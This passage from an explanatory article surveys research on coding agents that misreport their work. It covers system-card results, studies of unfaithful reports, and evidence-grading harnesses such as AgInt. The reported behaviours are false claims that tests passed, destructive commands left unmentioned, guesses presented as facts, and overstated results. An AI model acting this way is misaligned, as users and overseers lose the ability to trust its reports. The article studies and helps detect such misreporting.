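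Developers now measure this behaviour and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers misleading final messages on coding tasks, including false claims about completed actions and verification. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out its usual instructions against it, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

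Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. However, it more often agrees to state something it knows is false when an operator instructs it to and the harm seems low.

Two secondary accounts describe Anthropic's June 2026 system card. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. A rate that high probably comes from a test designed to provoke such summaries. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that, in the 886 internal sessions reviewed for the card, Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

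*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a study by outside researchers, compared agents' messages with their command logs. It ran 14 agent configurations 18 times each on small coding tasks and counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations never did. It is unknown how many of these seven runs involved false claims about tests.

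In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps of the experiment. Current agents therefore seem to rarely invent a test run when they can easily run the tests. But an agent's own tests can pass on code that fails other tests. In the same study, another agent, OpenCode, reported that its one test passed, but its work failed every hidden test.

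### Real checks that prove too little

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written to real developers. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more.

The team separately analysed 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected. In 235 of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. It had misreported the result of a check in 21, and whether or when it did something in 13. These cases leave out errors that no user noticed, so the true proportions may differ.

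Many of the agents had run a real check and drawn too much from it:

| What the agent ran | What it reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a code checker, keeping only one summary line of its output | "All clean" | the same line can appear when the checker finds errors, and a later check found one |
| a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real client | the plugin should start normally | the plugin still hung in the real program |
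| a health check on a live service | the new fix was "deployed and healthy" | the check described an older version |
| two tests of database indexes | "All tasks complete" | the code skipped the indexes in a case that the tests didn't cover |

A correct result from `longest_run` on [1,1,2] has the same weakness, because line 7 is still wrong.

The reports come from developers who chose to publish their sessions, recorded between January and April 2026. Almost all the sessions used Claude models, so the 37% figure may not apply to newer models or other companies' agents.

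Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from the same collection and a larger one. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and 22.6% of these involved an agent misreporting what it had done. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total number of episodes per user message fell, so the rise doesn't show that false reports became more frequent.

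Agents rarely corrected themselves. In 91.5% of the 1,504 episodes with a fix visible in the conversation, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The agent found the problem itself in 3% of them, so users who don't check may never learn of an error.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

When a well-calibrated model gives many predictions a 90% chance of being right, about 90% of them are. A user could then accept the most confident predictions and run the code to check the others.

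Some narrow results are encouraging. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) tested a small transformer that writes programs to match given inputs and outputs. A separate calibrator estimated how likely each program was to be correct, and gave most of the incorrect ones a probability close to zero.

Confidence has been less reliable for larger models that revise existing code. A common correction, Platt scaling, fits one curve that converts a model's confidence into a probability of being right. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes that earlier research found Platt scaling ineffective for program repair. Its own method fits the curve locally, which helped more with refining code than with repairing it. Neither study tested whether a model's confidence indicates when its prediction of an output is wrong.

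Asking the model the same question again can also expose an error. A deterministic program gives one output for each input, so if the model predicts two different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that applies a similar idea to generated code, drawing several samples to label each token "sure" or "unsure".

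Asking a model the same question several times helps when its mistakes vary, as QwQ-32B's did when it traced programs. But a model that misunderstands a string method may give the same wrong answer every time.

Rewording the question can also expose errors. Changing only the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score on CRUXEval by about 23 points, so it was right with one prompt and wrong with the other on at least that share of the functions. Most of these errors came with the new prompt, so a user who preferred the later answer would often have picked the wrong one. Running the code, where possible, shows which answer is right.

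### Letting fixed code grade the evidence

Ugare and Chandra's template makes the model write down its evidence, but nothing checks what it writes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, gave the checking to the harness, the scaffold around the model.

In their system, AgInt, the model proposes records, each answering a question on a form. The harness decides whether to admit a record and grades each question by the strongest evidence recorded for it. The table shows how the four grades apply to the claim that `longest_run` is wrong for [1,1,2,2,2].

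| Grade | What the harness has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | no evidence yet | the question of whether the function handles later runs |
| Filled | the model's own words | "The count is too low after the first run" |
| Cited | words with a reference to a file and line that exist | the same sentence, with a reference to line 7 |
| Witnessed | a result that the harness observed by running code | the harness calls the function and records 2 |

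The model can ask to finish at any time by proposing a verdict *v*. Each verdict has requirements, which are pairs of a question *s* and a minimum grade *g*. If *E* is the set of admitted records, the harness accepts *v* only if

grade(*s*, *E*) ≥ *g* for every required pair (*s*, *g*)

and no settled result in *E* contradicts *v*.

The harness blocks the model from accepting a patch after recording that a test would fail. It also blocks any verdict while a required analysis is still open. If the model writes that it has reproduced a crash, the record can be labelled "cited" at most, because only the harness can assign the label "witnessed".

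The harness only adds records, so a grade never falls. Its decision depends on which records it holds, not their order, so another person can recheck the decision without running the model. When He and colleagues rebuilt stored sets of records in 25 different orders, the harness always reached the same decision.

### Catching bad patches without running them

He and colleagues tested AgInt on 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, half of which had failed their tests. The agents could read the repository but couldn't run code. F1, the score for catching bad patches, ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad patches that the agent rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct.

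| Model | F1, plain agent | F1, template | F1, AgInt | Accuracy, plain agent | Accuracy, AgInt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.598 | 0.583 | 0.654 | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| GLM-5 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.543 | 0.547 | 0.630 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.171 | 0.162 | 0.494 | 0.547 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.496 | 0.062 | 0.427 |

The plain Qwen agent usually gave no verdict, which counted as a wrong answer.

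Going by its scores, GLM-5 caught 10 of the 64 bad patches as a plain agent and about 28 with AgInt. It also misjudged more good patches with AgInt, about 11 instead of 4. Opus 4.8 caught 29 bad patches alone and about 35 with AgInt, but it misjudged about five more good ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. Even with AgInt, both models missed a large share of the bad patches.

GLM-5's gain mostly disappeared on a harder set of 200 DeepSWE patches, again half of them bad. Its accuracy was 0.485 as a plain agent and 0.507 with AgInt, about the same as guessing. Opus 4.8 improved from 0.655 to 0.710, but He and colleagues had added a requirement based on what they knew of this benchmark and want to confirm the result on new data.

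To find out what caused the improvement on SWE-bench-Live, the team changed one part at a time for GLM-5. The original template scored 0.268. Storing the records and showing the model what was still missing raised the score to 0.301 with the same template. A redesigned form, with the harness enforcing its requirements, reached 0.383. The full system, which also set stricter requirements for accepting a patch and cleared old tool output from the model's view, reached 0.543.

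AgInt also helped GLM-5 locate faults. On Defects4J, GLM-5's top guess covered the whole fix for 40% of bugs with AgInt, compared with 14% with the plain agent. Most of this gain came from storing the records and showing what was missing. The team ran each AgInt setting three times but each comparison method only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why a cited line doesn't prove the claim

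A "cited" grade means only that the file and line exist. In the Django bug from the previous section, an agent could cite the line containing `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and state that it pads 476 to `0476`. The harness would find the line and award the grade, even though the file defines its own `format` and the call crashes. To check the claim, the harness would have to work out which function the name refers to, which it doesn't do. A citation still helps a reader open the file at the right place.

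The tests on patches and fault localisation required nothing stronger than "cited". A third experiment let the agents run code and required "witnessed". GLM-5 received 475 warnings of possible null dereferences, in which a program crashes because it tries to use an object that doesn't exist. The warnings came from two tools that scan Java code without running it. To confirm a warning, the agent had to write a small program that made the code crash at the exact line flagged.

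AgInt reproduced 293 of the crashes, while a plain agent that could also run code and faced the same check reproduced 253. On 117 warnings about unreleased resources, AgInt scored 62 and the plain agent 58. AgInt cost $3.66 per warning and the plain agent $8.83.

The team also tested whether the harness would accept false reports, using 142 pairs of programs in which one version had a bug and the other had it fixed. AgInt confirmed a bug in every faulty version and in none of the fixed ones, although the agent submitted attempted crashes for 138 of the fixed versions. However, two fake error traces that the researchers wrote by hand would have passed the check.

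A reproduced crash shows that the fault is real, but not that the rest of the software would ever trigger it. Failing to reproduce a crash doesn't show that the code is safe, and AgInt never reports that it does. The check also wouldn't catch the fault in `longest_run`, because that fault causes no crash.

### What to check

When an assistant claims that tests pass, a user can ask for the command that ran, its complete output and the version of the code it ran on. The complete output could have exposed the "All clean" report, and the version number would have exposed the wrong health check. When an assistant claims to have found a bug, the most useful evidence is an input that triggers it. A user can run `longest_run([1,1,2,2,2])` in seconds and see that it returns 2, even without following the assistant's explanation.

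A user should also ask which cases the check left out. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report on the plugin should have said that start-up took 19 milliseconds with a stand-in client and had not been checked in the real program. They haven't yet tested whether such reports help users make better decisions.

Tool builders can do some of this automatically, because the harness already records each command and its output. It can show these records next to the claim, and warn the user when an agent says tests pass but hasn't run any since its last edit. It could also label a stated output as a prediction when no run produced it.

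A model can check the whole report against the log. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 59.7% of those that human annotators had marked. Their detector, FaithDetector, directs the same model to look for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87.0% of the marked claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Because it still missed some, they recommend it as an aid to human review.
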